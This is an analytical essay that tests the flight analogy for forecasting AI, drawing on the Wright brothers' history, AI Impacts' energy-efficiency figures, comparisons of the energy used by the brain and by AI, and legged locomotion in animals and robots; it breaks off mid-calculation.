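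Cayley chose the right variable but was still "perfectly confident" that flight would come soon. To predict a date from a key variable, a forecaster also needs to know how much of it the technology requires.

### What the Wrights were stuck on

By 1901 engines were much lighter. Octave Chanute, an American engineer who built gliders, gave figures when he introduced the lecture that became Wright (1901), *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. He said engineers had long avoided the subject of flight because they could see that no motor was light enough. The table compares his figures with Cayley's estimate and with the engine the Wrights built for their 1903 machine. For the weight of that engine, it uses the 200 pounds the Wrights allowed for it.

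| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley's proposed steam engine, 1809 | 153–163 | about 10 |
| Locomotive, about 1886 | 200 | 8 |
| Lightest marine steam engine, about 1886 | 60 | 27 |
| Gas engines, 1901 | 12.5–15 | 110–132 |
| Lightest steam engines, 1901 | 10 | 164 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 17 | 99 |

The comparison is rough, because Cayley included fuel and water and Chanute didn't say what he included. Still, the lightest steam engines had improved sixfold in fifteen years, doubling about every six years. At that rate, a forecaster who got the necessary power wrong by a factor of two would get the date wrong by only about six years. This is a good reason to accept Kokotajlo's claim that engines determined the decade in which powered flight arrived. Cayley was so badly wrong partly because he wrote long before this rapid improvement.

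The table also shows that the Wrights didn't need the best engine of their time. In the 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright divided the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balance and steering, and he considered the first two largely solved. Nearly eight years earlier, a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground, but its builders couldn't balance or steer it. Wright had a reason to stress control because he was working on it, but Chanute also named stability as the important remaining problem. If they were right, engines were good enough about ten years before anybody flew. That still fits a claim about decades, but a ten-year gap is large in arguments about AI.

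The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal worked on balance without an engine. He made some two thousand glides from hilltops, shifting his body to keep level, but the Wrights calculated that this had given him only about five hours in the air over five years. He died in 1896 after a fall. According to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*, the brothers concluded that shifting the body was an inferior and potentially fatal way to control a flying machine.

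Wright and Wright explain in *The Early History of the Airplane* that a pilot has only so much weight and can move it only so far, while the force of a gust grows with wing area and wind speed. They therefore built wings that the pilot could twist, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. This method, called wing warping, used the wind to restore balance. The correcting force grew with the disturbing force, so the method would also work on bigger machines.

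The Wright brothers' gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. According to the tables, the first glider should have carried a man at an angle of 3 degrees in a wind of 21 miles per hour, but it needed nearly 20 degrees in a wind of 25. Recognised authorities disagreed by 50% even on the simplest case, the pressure of wind on a flat plate facing it squarely. The brothers stopped relying on other people's data and tested models in a wind tunnel, measuring nearly fifty shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5. In the autumn of 1902 they made almost a thousand glides with a machine based on the new figures.

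The engine was an easier job. The Wright brothers asked motor manufacturers for an engine that produced eight horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds. Most firms were too busy, so the brothers and their mechanic built one in their own shop. It ran on a test block six weeks after they started the design, and the finished version produced twelve horsepower. A good enough engine was no longer a special advantage, as Kokotajlo's account predicts.

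The Wright brothers' longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. In 1904 their machine still sometimes rolled over in a turn, whatever the pilot did, and they didn't completely fix this until the end of September 1905. Working out how to control the aircraft had taken them about six years from 1899, when Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution about his interest in flight. That is fast compared with evolution, and the brothers paid for the work themselves.

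### Whether more power can replace understanding

Kokotajlo sees two ways computing power can make up for missing ideas. Developers can use it to search for better designs, or they can build bigger networks so that cruder designs become good enough. He claims that more computing power makes a working design easier to find, not that any failed design will work if someone enlarges it. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times as powerful.

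The Wrights' engine supports this to some extent. Because it gave more power than they had planned, they could add 150 pounds to strengthen the wings and other parts. A better design could also substitute for a better engine. Their propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier builders had managed. At the rate engines were improving, it would have taken about two and a half years to get the same gain from a better engine.

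Engine power helped much less with balance. To show how easy flight would be with enormously powerful engines, Kokotajlo described a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. He later admitted that the low centre of gravity wouldn't have kept it stable. The Wrights had reported that early experimenters made a similar mistake when they hung the weight far below the wings, which made the machine swing like a pendulum. Strong engines do make some control problems easier to solve, but designers still have to understand them.

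How far computing power can substitute for new ideas in AI is an empirical question. Larger networks have repeatedly done better than smaller ones on the same tasks, which is more direct evidence than anything about aircraft. Those results don't show that every missing ability will improve with network size.

### What the Wrights kept and what they dropped

| Birds | The Wrights' 1903 machine |
|---|---|
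| Curved wings that carry the weight | Curved wings of cloth on a frame |
| Wings that change shape to keep balance | Wings that the pilot could twist |
| Muscles that are powerful for their weight | An engine about as powerful for its weight |
| Flapping to move forward | Two propellers |
| A tail that helps to control pitch | A horizontal surface in front of the wings |
| Feathers, and wings that fold | Neither |
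| Take-off from the ground or a branch | A 60-foot rail and a strong headwind |

Whether the Wright brothers "copied" a feature of birds depends on how specifically we describe it. They showed that a flapping wing was unnecessary, but they used a surface that moves through the air at an angle in both their wings and their propellers. They treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral, and designed theirs from the same tables they used for the wings.

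Someone who objects that AI lacks a feature of the brain should say what that feature does, because it is easier to argue that a function is necessary than that a particular mechanism is. The Wright brothers had to keep their aircraft balanced, but they didn't have to do it the way a bird does. Spikes in the brain are a mechanism, like feathers, so the objection that AI has no spikes is harder to defend than the objection that it can't remember what it did last week.

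### Objections to the flight case

The most obvious objection is that flight is only one case, and Kokotajlo agrees that one case is weak evidence. He would like someone to investigate more cases in which people tried to build something with an obvious biological counterpart. If flight turned out to be typical, he would count that as strong evidence that AI will come soon.

Other technologies might suggest the opposite. Physicists have made plasma hotter than the centre of the Sun, but nobody yet sells electricity from fusion. Fusion may not be a true counterexample, because the Sun works under very different conditions from a power station, and reactors may only need more heat and pressure. Tiny machines that copy themselves, as cells do, are a harder case for Kokotajlo. Engineers can already make extremely small parts, but they wouldn't obviously learn how to design the whole machine by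 making those parts more precisely.

A critic may also suspect that Kokotajlo chose the key variable in hindsight. He had his hunch before he collected the data, but he already knew when people first flew and roughly what equipment they used. Cayley's paper is a better reply, since Cayley named the variable without knowing how people would eventually fly. But other informed people named other variables. In 1901 Wilbur Wright would have picked control, and he thought progress was slow mainly because nobody had practiced enough in the air. A forecaster who followed him would have tracked hours of gliding and ignored engines. With AI, Kokotajlo assumes that size and training time are the key variables, and he acknowledges that the essay doesn't explain why.

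Some people object, correctly, that the inventors of the aeroplane learned from birds. Cayley weighed and measured many birds, and he used the rook, which has about a square foot of wing per pound of body weight, to estimate how much a curved surface could carry. Wilbur Wright read a book on animal mechanics before he read the modern work on flight, and he thought that buzzards righted themselves by twisting their wingtips.

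But this is compatible with Kokotajlo's argument, which counts inspiration from biology among the reasons a missing feature may arrive quickly, though it does count against the stronger view that engineers can ignore biology. Wright also noticed how hard it is to learn from watching alone. A bird balances so well that nobody can see the skill, and people "only learn to appreciate it" when they try to imitate it. Similarly, AI researchers took the idea of many adjustable connections from the brain, then tried copying more of its details, such as neurons that communicate in spikes. So far, spiking networks have been harder to train than ordinary ones.

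Aircraft can't do most of what birds do. No airliner can catch a goat, push a rival's eggs out of a nest or hover at a flower. People sometimes make this point as a joke about critics of AI, since an airline doesn't need any of those abilities. The joke relies on everyone already agreeing on what aircraft are for. Someone who wanted a machine to perch on a branch would have good reason to care about what aircraft lack. Kokotajlo is forecasting AI that transforms society, and he thinks powerful research tools might do that without matching people in every respect. His argument gives much less support to a forecast that AI will soon do everything a person can.

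### Data efficiency

Kokotajlo applies the two premises to data efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. The weak version of the objection is that transformative AI is not near because people learn from far less data than AI systems do, and a person who learned as slowly as AI would be severely disabled. He replies that a bird as wasteful of energy as an aeroplane would soon die, but aeroplanes work fine.

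He then builds a better version, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. For the first premise, an objector can point out that plenty of data exists for driving trucks or answering calls, but AI that did only those jobs wouldn't transform society. Transformative AI would have to do things like run companies and design new chips. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes at such work, and its skills might be out of date by the time it had enough experience.

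To support the second premise, the objector can say that researchers have tried for decades to make AI learn as efficiently as people. Larger networks learn more from the same data, but if the trend continues, even networks a few orders of magnitude bigger will still be behind people. Searching for a better design by brute force might take too long, given how long evolution took.

Kokotajlo considered this a good argument but didn't accept it. He hadn't checked its factual claims, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that in 1895 someone could have argued just as plausibly that flight required a bird's energy efficiency, or that control would take many decades. Both arguments would have been wrong, because aircraft could fly without that efficiency and control didn't take that long.

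A thirteen-year-old has heard about a hundred million words, while developers train large language models on more than ten trillion, about 100,000 times as many. These models can still write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, so such work doesn't require learning from scratch as efficiently as a child does.

The first premise depends on how much data a system needs to learn a new job after its main training. This is much less than the main training itself takes, since a trained language model can often pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its instructions. Larger models also tend to be better at this, which counts against the second premise. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each and on average outscored human testers. But a video game gives a score immediately, and losing does no harm. Running a company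 provides little clear feedback, some of which takes years to arrive, so Cotra's concern still applies there.

### Continual learning

In 2025 several critics of forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, placed more emphasis on continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a job by doing it. A new employee makes mistakes, remembers them and becomes more useful over the following months. Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so the model can use information from the current conversation but starts the next one with the same weights.

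This objection is better than most because it is based on a function of the brain that employers would clearly care about. Whether the first premise holds depends on what else could perform that function. Models with fixed weights already carry out long programming tasks. They can work from large amounts of text at once and keep written notes for later sessions, and developers can train the next version on records of what went wrong. A person with no long-term memory could do much office work with an excellent notebook. But notes are a poor substitute when a skill is hard to put into words, such as judging which of two research ideas will work out. So continual learning is probably unnecessary for many profitable uses of AI, though it may be necessary for replacing an experienced researcher.

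The second premise is harder to judge. Developers can already change a model's weights after training, but teaching the model new material can damage what it learned before, and updating a separate copy for each customer costs money. Neither problem seems like it would take evolutionary timescales to solve. But researchers have known about the first since the late 1980s and still haven't completely solved it. For most of that time they worked with very small networks, so their failures are only modest evidence about large ones.

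An objector could strengthen the case by giving models the same job for several months, with full notes on their earlier mistakes. If the models kept making those mistakes, notes would look like a poor replacement for continual learning. If much larger models did no better with the same notes, there would also be less reason to expect making models larger to solve the problem.

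## Choosing what to measure: energy use in flight and in computing

Kokotajlo assumes in his arguments about AI that aeroplanes waste energy and birds don't. That was true of the Wright brothers' machine. For later aircraft, whether it is true depends on which aircraft we include and how we measure energy use.

### AI Impacts' flight study

The most detailed comparison is AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), which covers two animals and nine machines. It uses two measures. The first is the distance a flyer covers per unit of energy. The second multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass to account for the weight it moves.

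AI Impacts chose the entries informally. It began with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly, whose scores on the second measure turned out to be surprisingly similar. It then looked for machines that use very little fuel, such as a pedal-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel and a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol. It added several other aircraft "for reasons that are now obscure", and left out tiny drones because it couldn't find data on them.

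The table gives AI Impacts' central estimates for most of the entries, including one that it added later.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.12 | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
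| Airbus A320 | 0.47 | 0.0078 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (added in 2022) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

In December 2020 the best animal beat the best machine on both measures. A post announcing the end of the project, *Flights of wonder*, summed up the result as "Evolution mostly won." The albatross scored 2 to 8 times as high as the 747 on mass times distance, and the monarch scored 3,000 to 20,000 times as high as the model aeroplane on distance alone.

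On 21 October 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, an uncrewed solar-powered aircraft, to the study's wiki page, AI Impacts (2020). The Zephyr scored 37 to 80 times as high as the albatross on mass times distance, which put engineered aircraft ahead on that measure. The monarch's lead on distance per energy fell to a factor of about 200.

AI Impacts called its results weak evidence about what either side could achieve, because the sample was small and nobody had designed any of the machines purely for these measures. The paramotor flight, for example, was an attempt at a record open only to paramotors. But the 2022 reversal has a bigger problem, which basic physics shows.

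### Weight, lift and drag

Distance travelled per unit of energy mostly measures how light something is. A monarch butterfly weighs 0.6 grams and a half-loaded 747 weighs about 290 tonnes, nearly 500 million times as much. On the same energy, the butterfly goes about 170 million times as far. After adjusting for weight, the 747 is about three times as efficient.

Life Itself's *Planes II*, a chapter by the physicist David MacKay, explains why the second measure is fairer. In level flight, a flyer's lift equals its weight, and its engines or muscles have to provide a thrust equal to the drag. The lift-to-drag ratio, $L/D$, is therefore the weight a flyer can hold up per unit of thrust. For a flyer of mass $m$ that covers a distance $d$, the energy used is

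$$E = \frac{m g d}{\eta\,(L/D)},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and $\eta$ is the propulsive efficiency, meaning the fraction of the energy in the fuel or food that goes into pushing the flyer forward. Rearranging gives

$$g \times \frac{m d}{E} = \eta \times \frac{L}{D}.$$

So multiplying a score in kg·m/J by 9.81 gives the lift-to-drag ratio times the propulsive efficiency. AI Impacts didn't run this check, but it only takes arithmetic on the published figures. (Engineers often turn the score upside down and call it the cost of transport, which they also use for things that walk.)

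For the 747, the result is $0.61 \times 9.81 = 6$. Life Itself gives a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 for an earlier 747 and an efficiency of about a third for jet engines, which multiplied together also make 6. The C21 Project's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, from the University of British Columbia, makes a similar calculation from the angle at which a 747 glides with its engines off, and comes within about 10% of the fuel use that airlines report.

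The flyer's size no longer appears in the equation. This explains why the 2020 entries differed by less than a factor of 100 on mass times distance, but by more than a factor of 100 million on distance alone. In 2020 AI Impacts suspected that the narrow range was natural for some reason, and that more effort wouldn't easily produce much better scores. It left this remark out of the 2022 version, but it was probably right. Life Itself estimates that two of the main improvements still open to airliners would cut energy use by only 7.5% (smoother airflow over the wings) and 9% (a body that blends into the wings).

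### The energy missing from the Zephyr's score

The same check gives the Zephyr a score of about 1,100. Airliners have lift-to-drag ratios of about 20, and the best competition gliders have ratios a little over 70. Propulsive efficiency can't be more than 1, so no known wing could produce a score near 1,100 unless the calculation left out most of the energy.

The calculation is in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022). The aircraft carries 24 kilograms of batteries that store 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or about 37,600 kilojoules in total. It flew 56,000 kilometres in the summer of 2022, so AI Impacts divided one by the other:

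$$\frac{56{,}000{,}000\ \text{m}}{37{,}600\ \text{kJ}} \approx 1{,}490\ \text{m/kJ}.$$

This divides the whole flight by a single battery charge. But the Zephyr runs entirely on sunlight and recharges its battery so it can fly at night, as Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* explains. AI Impacts noted that it hadn't counted energy from the sun, but leaving that energy out makes the score depend on how long the flight lasted. If the Zephyr had stayed up twice as long, its score would have doubled to 2,200 even though the aircraft was no more efficient.

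AI Impacts says the Zephyr flew for 26 days. According to the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022), the flight lasted 64 days, and 26 days was the previous record. If the Zephyr emptied and refilled its battery once a day, it used about 64 charges, which lowers the score from 1,100 to 17. The motors also ran during the day. If they used as much energy then as at night, the score is about 9, and the aircraft covered about 12 metres per kilojoule.

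These assumptions are crude, but under them both 2020 results hold again. The albatross, with a score of 22, is ahead of every machine, and the model aeroplane, at 32 metres per kilojoule, is the best machine on distance per energy. Counting all the sunlight that falls on the panels, most of which they can't convert, would lower the Zephyr's score further.

### Wind and the albatross

The albatross's score of 22 also looks too high. Life Itself gives the bird a lift-to-drag ratio of 20, so a score of 22 would require muscles more than 100% efficient, and real muscles are about 25% efficient. An albatross flapping all the way through still air would score about $20 \times 0.25 = 5$, slightly less than a 747.

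A wandering albatross gets much of the energy it needs to fly from the wind. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, divided the birds' average ground speed, 12 metres per second, by the power their bodies use in flight, about 50 watts. Keeping a 9.3-kilogram bird aloft at that speed takes about 55 watts of mechanical power if its lift-to-drag ratio is 20, but muscles that are 25% efficient could supply at most 12 watts from the 50 the body uses. The albatross gets the rest from the difference in wind speed between heights, by climbing into the faster wind well above the waves and then turning back down. Maywar, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance*, also stress how strongly air movement affects the energy an animal uses to fly.

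The monarch's figure depends even more on energy from moving air. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) describes its estimates as very rough. Its high estimate assumes that the butterfly soars 85% of the time, based on one unusually good day of observations, and its low estimate assumes half the time. A monarch uses about 24 to 31 times as much energy flapping as gliding, according to calculations cited in the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99*. In the high estimate, soaring raises the distance per joule from 143 metres to 595.

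Leaving out the wind is reasonable when estimating how much food an albatross needs, because the bird doesn't have to eat to get the wind's energy, but it's a mistake when judging whether evolution or engineers produced the more efficient flyer. A glider pilot can cross a mountain range on rising air without burning any fuel, so the accounting AI Impacts used for the albatross would give the glider an infinite score. AI Impacts excluded gliders by including only flyers that power themselves. When wind and solar energy are counted, the albatross, the 747 and the Zephyr score between about 5 and 9, too close for such rough estimates to show which is most efficient.

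The result also depends on when the machine was built. The Wright Flyer scored about 0.4, some 50 times worse than AI Impacts' figure for the albatross. Engineers have since improved both parts of the score. C21 Project gives lift-to-drag ratios of about 8 for a flying boat of 1920 and about 20 for a Boeing 767 of 1985, and says that engine efficiency doubled in the last 50 years. Anyone who assumes a roughly constant gap between natural and artificial designs, as some AI forecasters do, would have to say which decade's aircraft they are using to measure it.

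### The brain's 20 watts

A watt is a rate of energy use, so comparing the watts used by a brain and a chip doesn't show which is more efficient. That also depends on how much work each does. People often claim that the brain is far more efficient than AI because it runs on about 20 watts, while an H100, a chip that many AI companies use, draws up to 700. The table compares the two in four ways, and several of its figures are rough estimates.

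| Measure | Human brain | AI system | Lower energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power while running | 20 W | up to 700 W for one H100 | Brain, by 35 times |
| One token of text | 2–6 J | similar or less for some models | AI, or about even |
| A short answer that takes a person five minutes | 1.7 Wh | 0.24 Wh | AI, by 7 times |
| Learning | 3.5 MWh over 20 years | 10–40 GWh for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP | Brain, by about 3,000 to 11,000 times |

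The figures for tokens, the pieces of words that language models process, follow a method from *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025). People converse at 100 to 300 words a minute, and the paper counts two tokens per word, so a brain running at 20 watts uses 2 to 6 joules per token. Olin-Ammentorp found that language models running on an older chip, the A10, could match or beat people on energy per token.

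The paper included any model that scored at least as well as GPT-2 on a set of tests. GPT-2, a 2019 model, often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, so its tokens are no substitute for a person's words, even if they take little energy to produce. Deciding which models to include poses the same difficulty as deciding which aircraft to include.

Olin-Ammentorp also compared the energy per operation, counting each signal that crosses a synapse (a connection between neurons) as one operation. He estimates that the brain does about 20 trillion of these per joule, more than most AI chips. The paper lists 500 billion synapses, each active 0.7 times a second, but the estimate requires 500 trillion, so "billion" is presumably a slip that makes the count a thousand times too small. Other estimates of the number of synapses are closer to 100 trillion, which would cut the brain's figure to about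 3.5 trillion operations per joule. Nobody knows how many computer operations one synaptic signal is equivalent to.

### Energy per answer

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including energy for cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If a person needed five minutes to write an equally good answer, their brain would use seven times as much energy as Gemini, and their whole body would use several times more than their brain.

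This calculation counts all of the brain's energy use toward the answer, although the brain would have used most of that energy anyway. Concentrating hard raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%. If we count only that extra watt, the person uses about 0.08 watt-hours to produce the answer, a third of what the computer uses.

The result also depends on the task. Suppose an AI system writes 500,000 tokens during a long programming task, at 2 joules each. It would use a million joules, enough to run a human brain for almost 14 hours. The brain of a programmer who finished the task in a day's work would use less. The token count and the energy per token are invented, but systems that reason at length or work on their own do use far more energy than a median prompt requires.

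Like the albatross, language models get help that these figures leave out. Olin-Ammentorp's example is a driver who hears a strange rumble from a front wheel and later types a question about it to a language model. The driver has already picked the rumble out of the traffic, the weather and the car's normal noises, so the model doesn't have to do that filtering. The paper estimates that people take in around two gigabytes of sensory information a second and act on it at about ten bits a second.

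### Energy for learning

Olin-Ammentorp estimated the energy for training a leading model by multiplying about $10^{25}$ operations by the energy per operation on the most efficient supercomputers. At roughly 70 billion operations per joule, this comes to about 40 gigawatt-hours. The true figure is probably lower, because supercomputer rankings measure efficiency using more precise arithmetic than AI training needs. H100s that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second and draw 1,400 watts, including their share of the servers and cooling, would use about 10 gigawatt-hours. But $10^{25}$ operations is a small run for a leading model, and GPT-4 probably used about twice that in 2022.

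A brain running at 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, or about 14 over an eighty-year life. By either figure, the brain uses far less energy than the computing system it is compared with.

But a developer can train a model once and copy it, whereas each person has to learn separately. If a service gives a billion answers a day for 100 days, training adds 0.1 to 0.4 watt-hours to each answer. Spreading the energy a person uses in their first twenty years over 80,000 hours of work adds about 3.7 watt-hours to each five-minute answer. With learning included, the person uses 8 to 16 times as much energy as the AI on the short answer, up from 7 times, even though training the AI used thousands of times more energy than one person's upbringing.

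People use much less energy than AI models when only one person needs to learn something new. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, takes 0.1% to 1% of the operations used in the original training. For the training run above, that would take at least 10 megawatt-hours. A person could take a week-long course while their brain used 3.4 kilowatt-hours. The gap is smaller for many practical purposes, because some ways of fine-tuning use much less energy, including some that adjust 1% of the model's weights or fewer, and sometimes new instructions are enough.

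### Matching the measure to the forecast

A forecaster should choose a measure that the forecast depends on and that both natural selection and engineers pushed designs to improve. Distance per unit of energy fails the second condition because it is highest for designs that move very little weight, which no airline wants. Mass times distance per unit of energy is better, since wasting energy means a bird needs more food and an airline spends more on fuel. But airlines care more about moving the load than the aircraft. Life Itself estimates that only about a third of a full 747 freighter's weight is cargo, so the energy used per tonne of cargo is about three times the energy used per tonne of total weight.

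Energy per answer is a weaker measure than people on either side of the AI debate usually admit. Natural selection kept the brain's energy use down, but it didn't shape the brain to answer typed questions. AI companies try to save electricity, but they have usually spent more on chips than on power.

Whether energy matters depends on the forecast. Someone predicting when employers will replace staff with AI should compare the full cost of finished work of the same quality. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a median Gemini prompt costs about two thousandths of a cent, and the food that runs a brain for five minutes also costs very little compared with five minutes' wages.

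Energy per job is the right measure for forecasting how much work AI could do with a limited power supply. One gigawatt could power about four billion median Gemini prompts an hour. If each prompt saved a person five minutes, that would equal about 350 million people working at once. The number would be much smaller for long programming tasks, so the forecaster has to know what the work is.

Comparing watts becomes useful again for a robot that carries its own computer. The robot has only its own surroundings to deal with, so it can't save energy the way a data centre does, by having each chip handle many people's requests together. An H100 at full power would drain a one-kilowatt-hour battery in under an hour and a half, while a brain could run on the same energy for 50 hours.

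## Fixing the task and comparing whole systems: cars, legs and running robots

A robot that carries its own battery also has to cope with whatever terrain it meets, which a comparison of watts leaves out. The popular claim that cars beat legs leaves out terrain too, and it is neither true nor false until the terrain is specified. Any family car will outrun any horse on a motorway, but a goat will outrun the car on a slope of loose rubble.

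Even a gentle slope can change the result. In the nineteenth century, Scientific American's *The Mechanics of Walking* compared walking with riding a velocipede, an early bicycle with pedals fixed to the front wheel. The velocipede had the advantage on level ground and downhill. The article guessed that the two would be about equal on a rise of a third of an inch per foot (just under 3%), and that legs would win on steeper hills. This was an opinion rather than a measurement, and the velocipede had only one gear.

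### The energy cost of moving a person

In the 1970s Vance Tucker, a zoologist at Duke University, compared animals and vehicles by their cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance. Tucker (1973), in *Bird Metabolism During Flight*, writes it as

$$\text{cost of transport} = \frac{P}{W V},$$

where $P$ is the power going in, $W$ is the weight and $V$ is the speed at which the ratio is lowest. The units cancel, leaving a plain number, and a lower number is better. For a 35-gram budgerigar in flight, Tucker's equation gives about 1.

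Wilson (1973), in *Bicycle Technology*, used Tucker's data to compare the energy use of many kinds of travellers. A walking man used about 0.75 calories per gram per kilometre (a cost of transport of 0.32), and a man on a bicycle used about 0.15 (a cost of transport of 0.064). A horse, a salmon and a jet airliner all used less energy than the walker by this measure, and the cyclist used the least.

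The energy needed to move on legs varies too. Heglund and Taylor (1988), in *Speed, Stride Frequency and Energy Cost per Stride*, studied a six-fold difference between mouse-sized and horse-sized animals in the energy needed to move each kilogram of body. The figure varies even for people. Saibene and Minetti (2002), in *Biomechanical and physiological aspects of legged locomotion in humans*, put the minimum for walking at about 2 joules per kilogram per metre, or 0.20 when divided by gravitational acceleration. They probably subtracted the energy a person uses while standing still.

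Wilson attributes the cyclist's advantage to how muscles work. A muscle uses energy whenever it is tense, even if nothing moves, so even standing is tiring. A walker also lifts and lowers the whole body, speeds up and slows down each leg, and loses energy every time a foot hits the ground. A cyclist sits, and the downward push of one leg raises the other. Scientific American's *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature's Most Efficient Traveler* adds that wheels let the rider coast without pedalling.

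A car is harder to compare because most of the mass it moves is its own. A 1,500-kilogram petrol car that burns 7 litres per 100 kilometres uses about 2,240 joules per metre, at 32 megajoules per litre. The table assumes that each person weighs 75 kilograms, the bicycle weighs 30 pounds (Wilson's figure for a touring model), and passengers don't change the car's fuel use.

| Traveller | Cost of transport, counting all the weight that moves | Cost of transport, counting only the people |
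|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Person cycling | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Petrol car, driver alone | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| Petrol car, four people | 0.13 | 0.76 |

The car is more than twice as efficient as a walker if we count all the weight, but more than nine times worse if we count only the driver. The choice hardly matters for the bicycle, which weighs less than a fifth as much as its rider, but the car weighs twenty times as much as its driver. A commuter, like an airline carrying cargo, cares more about the right-hand column, although it leaves out time, which is usually why people drive.

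The cyclist's lead also depends on which energy uses are counted. *Energy and Labor Intensity of Walking* includes indirect uses, such as making shoes, and estimates 1,380 British thermal units per passenger-mile for walking in 1971 and 1,340 for cycling. This reduces cycling's advantage from the five-fold difference Wilson reported to 3%. Shoes alone account for a quarter of the walking figure.

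### Who built the roads

None of these figures include the road. People had used wheels for more than 5,000 years before anyone built a really effective self-propelled road vehicle, and Wilson reports that early steam carriages failed because they were heavy and cumbersome. Light engines helped change this, and so did better roads. Wilson writes that the bicycle "quite literally paved the way for the automobile". British cyclists founded a touring club in 1878 and a Roads Improvement Association in 1886, and they pressed successfully for better roads. The bicycle manufacturer Albert Pope founded a similar movement in the United States.

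The car's later success therefore depended on roads that people had begun to improve for a different machine. A forecaster in 1870 who extrapolated from tests of steam carriages on farm tracks would have been far too pessimistic about cars. One who relied on how well wheels roll on a smooth floor would have overestimated how well they work on farm tracks, and would still have had to guess who would pay to pave the tracks.

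### Five parts of a runner

Legged robots allow a closer comparison than cars do, because they do the same job as animals in roughly the same way. In *Why animals can outrun robots*, a review published in *Science Robotics* in April 2024, Burden, Libby and colleagues asked why animals run so much better than robots. They used "running" for any movement in which limbs touch the ground intermittently, including walking and jumping.

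The comparison of whole runners used three measures. Range is how far a runner gets on its own, agility covers speed, jumping and turning, and robustness means maintaining range and agility when the runner or its surroundings change. Animals did better than robots on all three. A rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight without tiring, and many lizards and insects shed a limb to distract a predator and keep running. Robots of the time slowed down badly under a heavy load or with a damaged leg.

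Burden and colleagues then split runners into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (the muscles or motors), sensing and control. The table gives some of the figures from *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024).

| Subsystem | Measure | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Stored energy, kWh/kg | 6.7 (fat) | 2.7 (petrol), 0.2 (battery) |
| Power | Delivered power, kW/kg | 1.2 | 0.2 (petrol), 10.9 (battery) |
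| Frame | Stiffness for density, MPa·m³/kg | under 10 (bone, insect cuticle) | 71 (carbon fibre) |
| Frame | Strength for density, kPa·m³/kg | under 90 (bone, insect cuticle) | 516 (carbon fibre) |
| Actuation | Power, W/kg | 50–350 (muscle) | 1,000–10,000 (electric motor) |
| Actuation | Peak torque, N·m/kg | 6–133 (muscle) | 14–164 (electric motor) |
| Sensing | Smallest strain detected | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
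| Sensing | Number of strain sensors | 100–10,000 | about 10 |
| Control | Signal delay, as a fraction of a leg's natural period | 0.004 | 0.000005 |
| Control | Number of neurons | 1 million–86 billion | 10,000–1 million |

Engineered parts match or beat biological ones on most rows. The exceptions are stored energy, the number of strain sensors and the number of neurons.

The researchers chose these data informally from published measurements of representative animals and robots, preferring measures that don't depend much on size. They left out any technology that no self-contained runner uses. Spider silk is very strong, but no animal has a skeleton made of it, and nuclear reactors power submarines but not running robots. They didn't call the result a meta-analysis, which would pool many studies into an average, because they found no principled way to weight such different organisms and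 machines, such as a cockroach against a cheetah.

Single rows therefore need careful reading. The main text puts the energy in fat at 50 times that in batteries, but the supplement's figures give about 33. An animal's delivered power is given per unit weight of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, which leaves out the weight of the gut, heart and lungs that supply them. The neuron counts for machines come from chips that imitate the brain's spikes, which robots don't need. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that the neuron count matters much: some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons. Correcting the energy and power figures wouldn't change which side is ahead, but the doubt about neuron count makes the brain's lead less important.

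### Ranger's 65 kilometres

Ranger, a robot from Cornell University, shows how much a single record can hide. In May 2011 it walked 40.5 miles, or 65 kilometres, on one battery charge, which Bhounsule, Cortell and Ruina (2012), in *Design and control of Ranger*, describe as a distance record for robots. Gizmag (2011) reports that it took almost 31 hours and 307.75 laps of an indoor track, with people steering by radio. The robot weighed 9.9 kilograms, drew 16 watts and averaged 0.59 metres per second, so its cost of transport was

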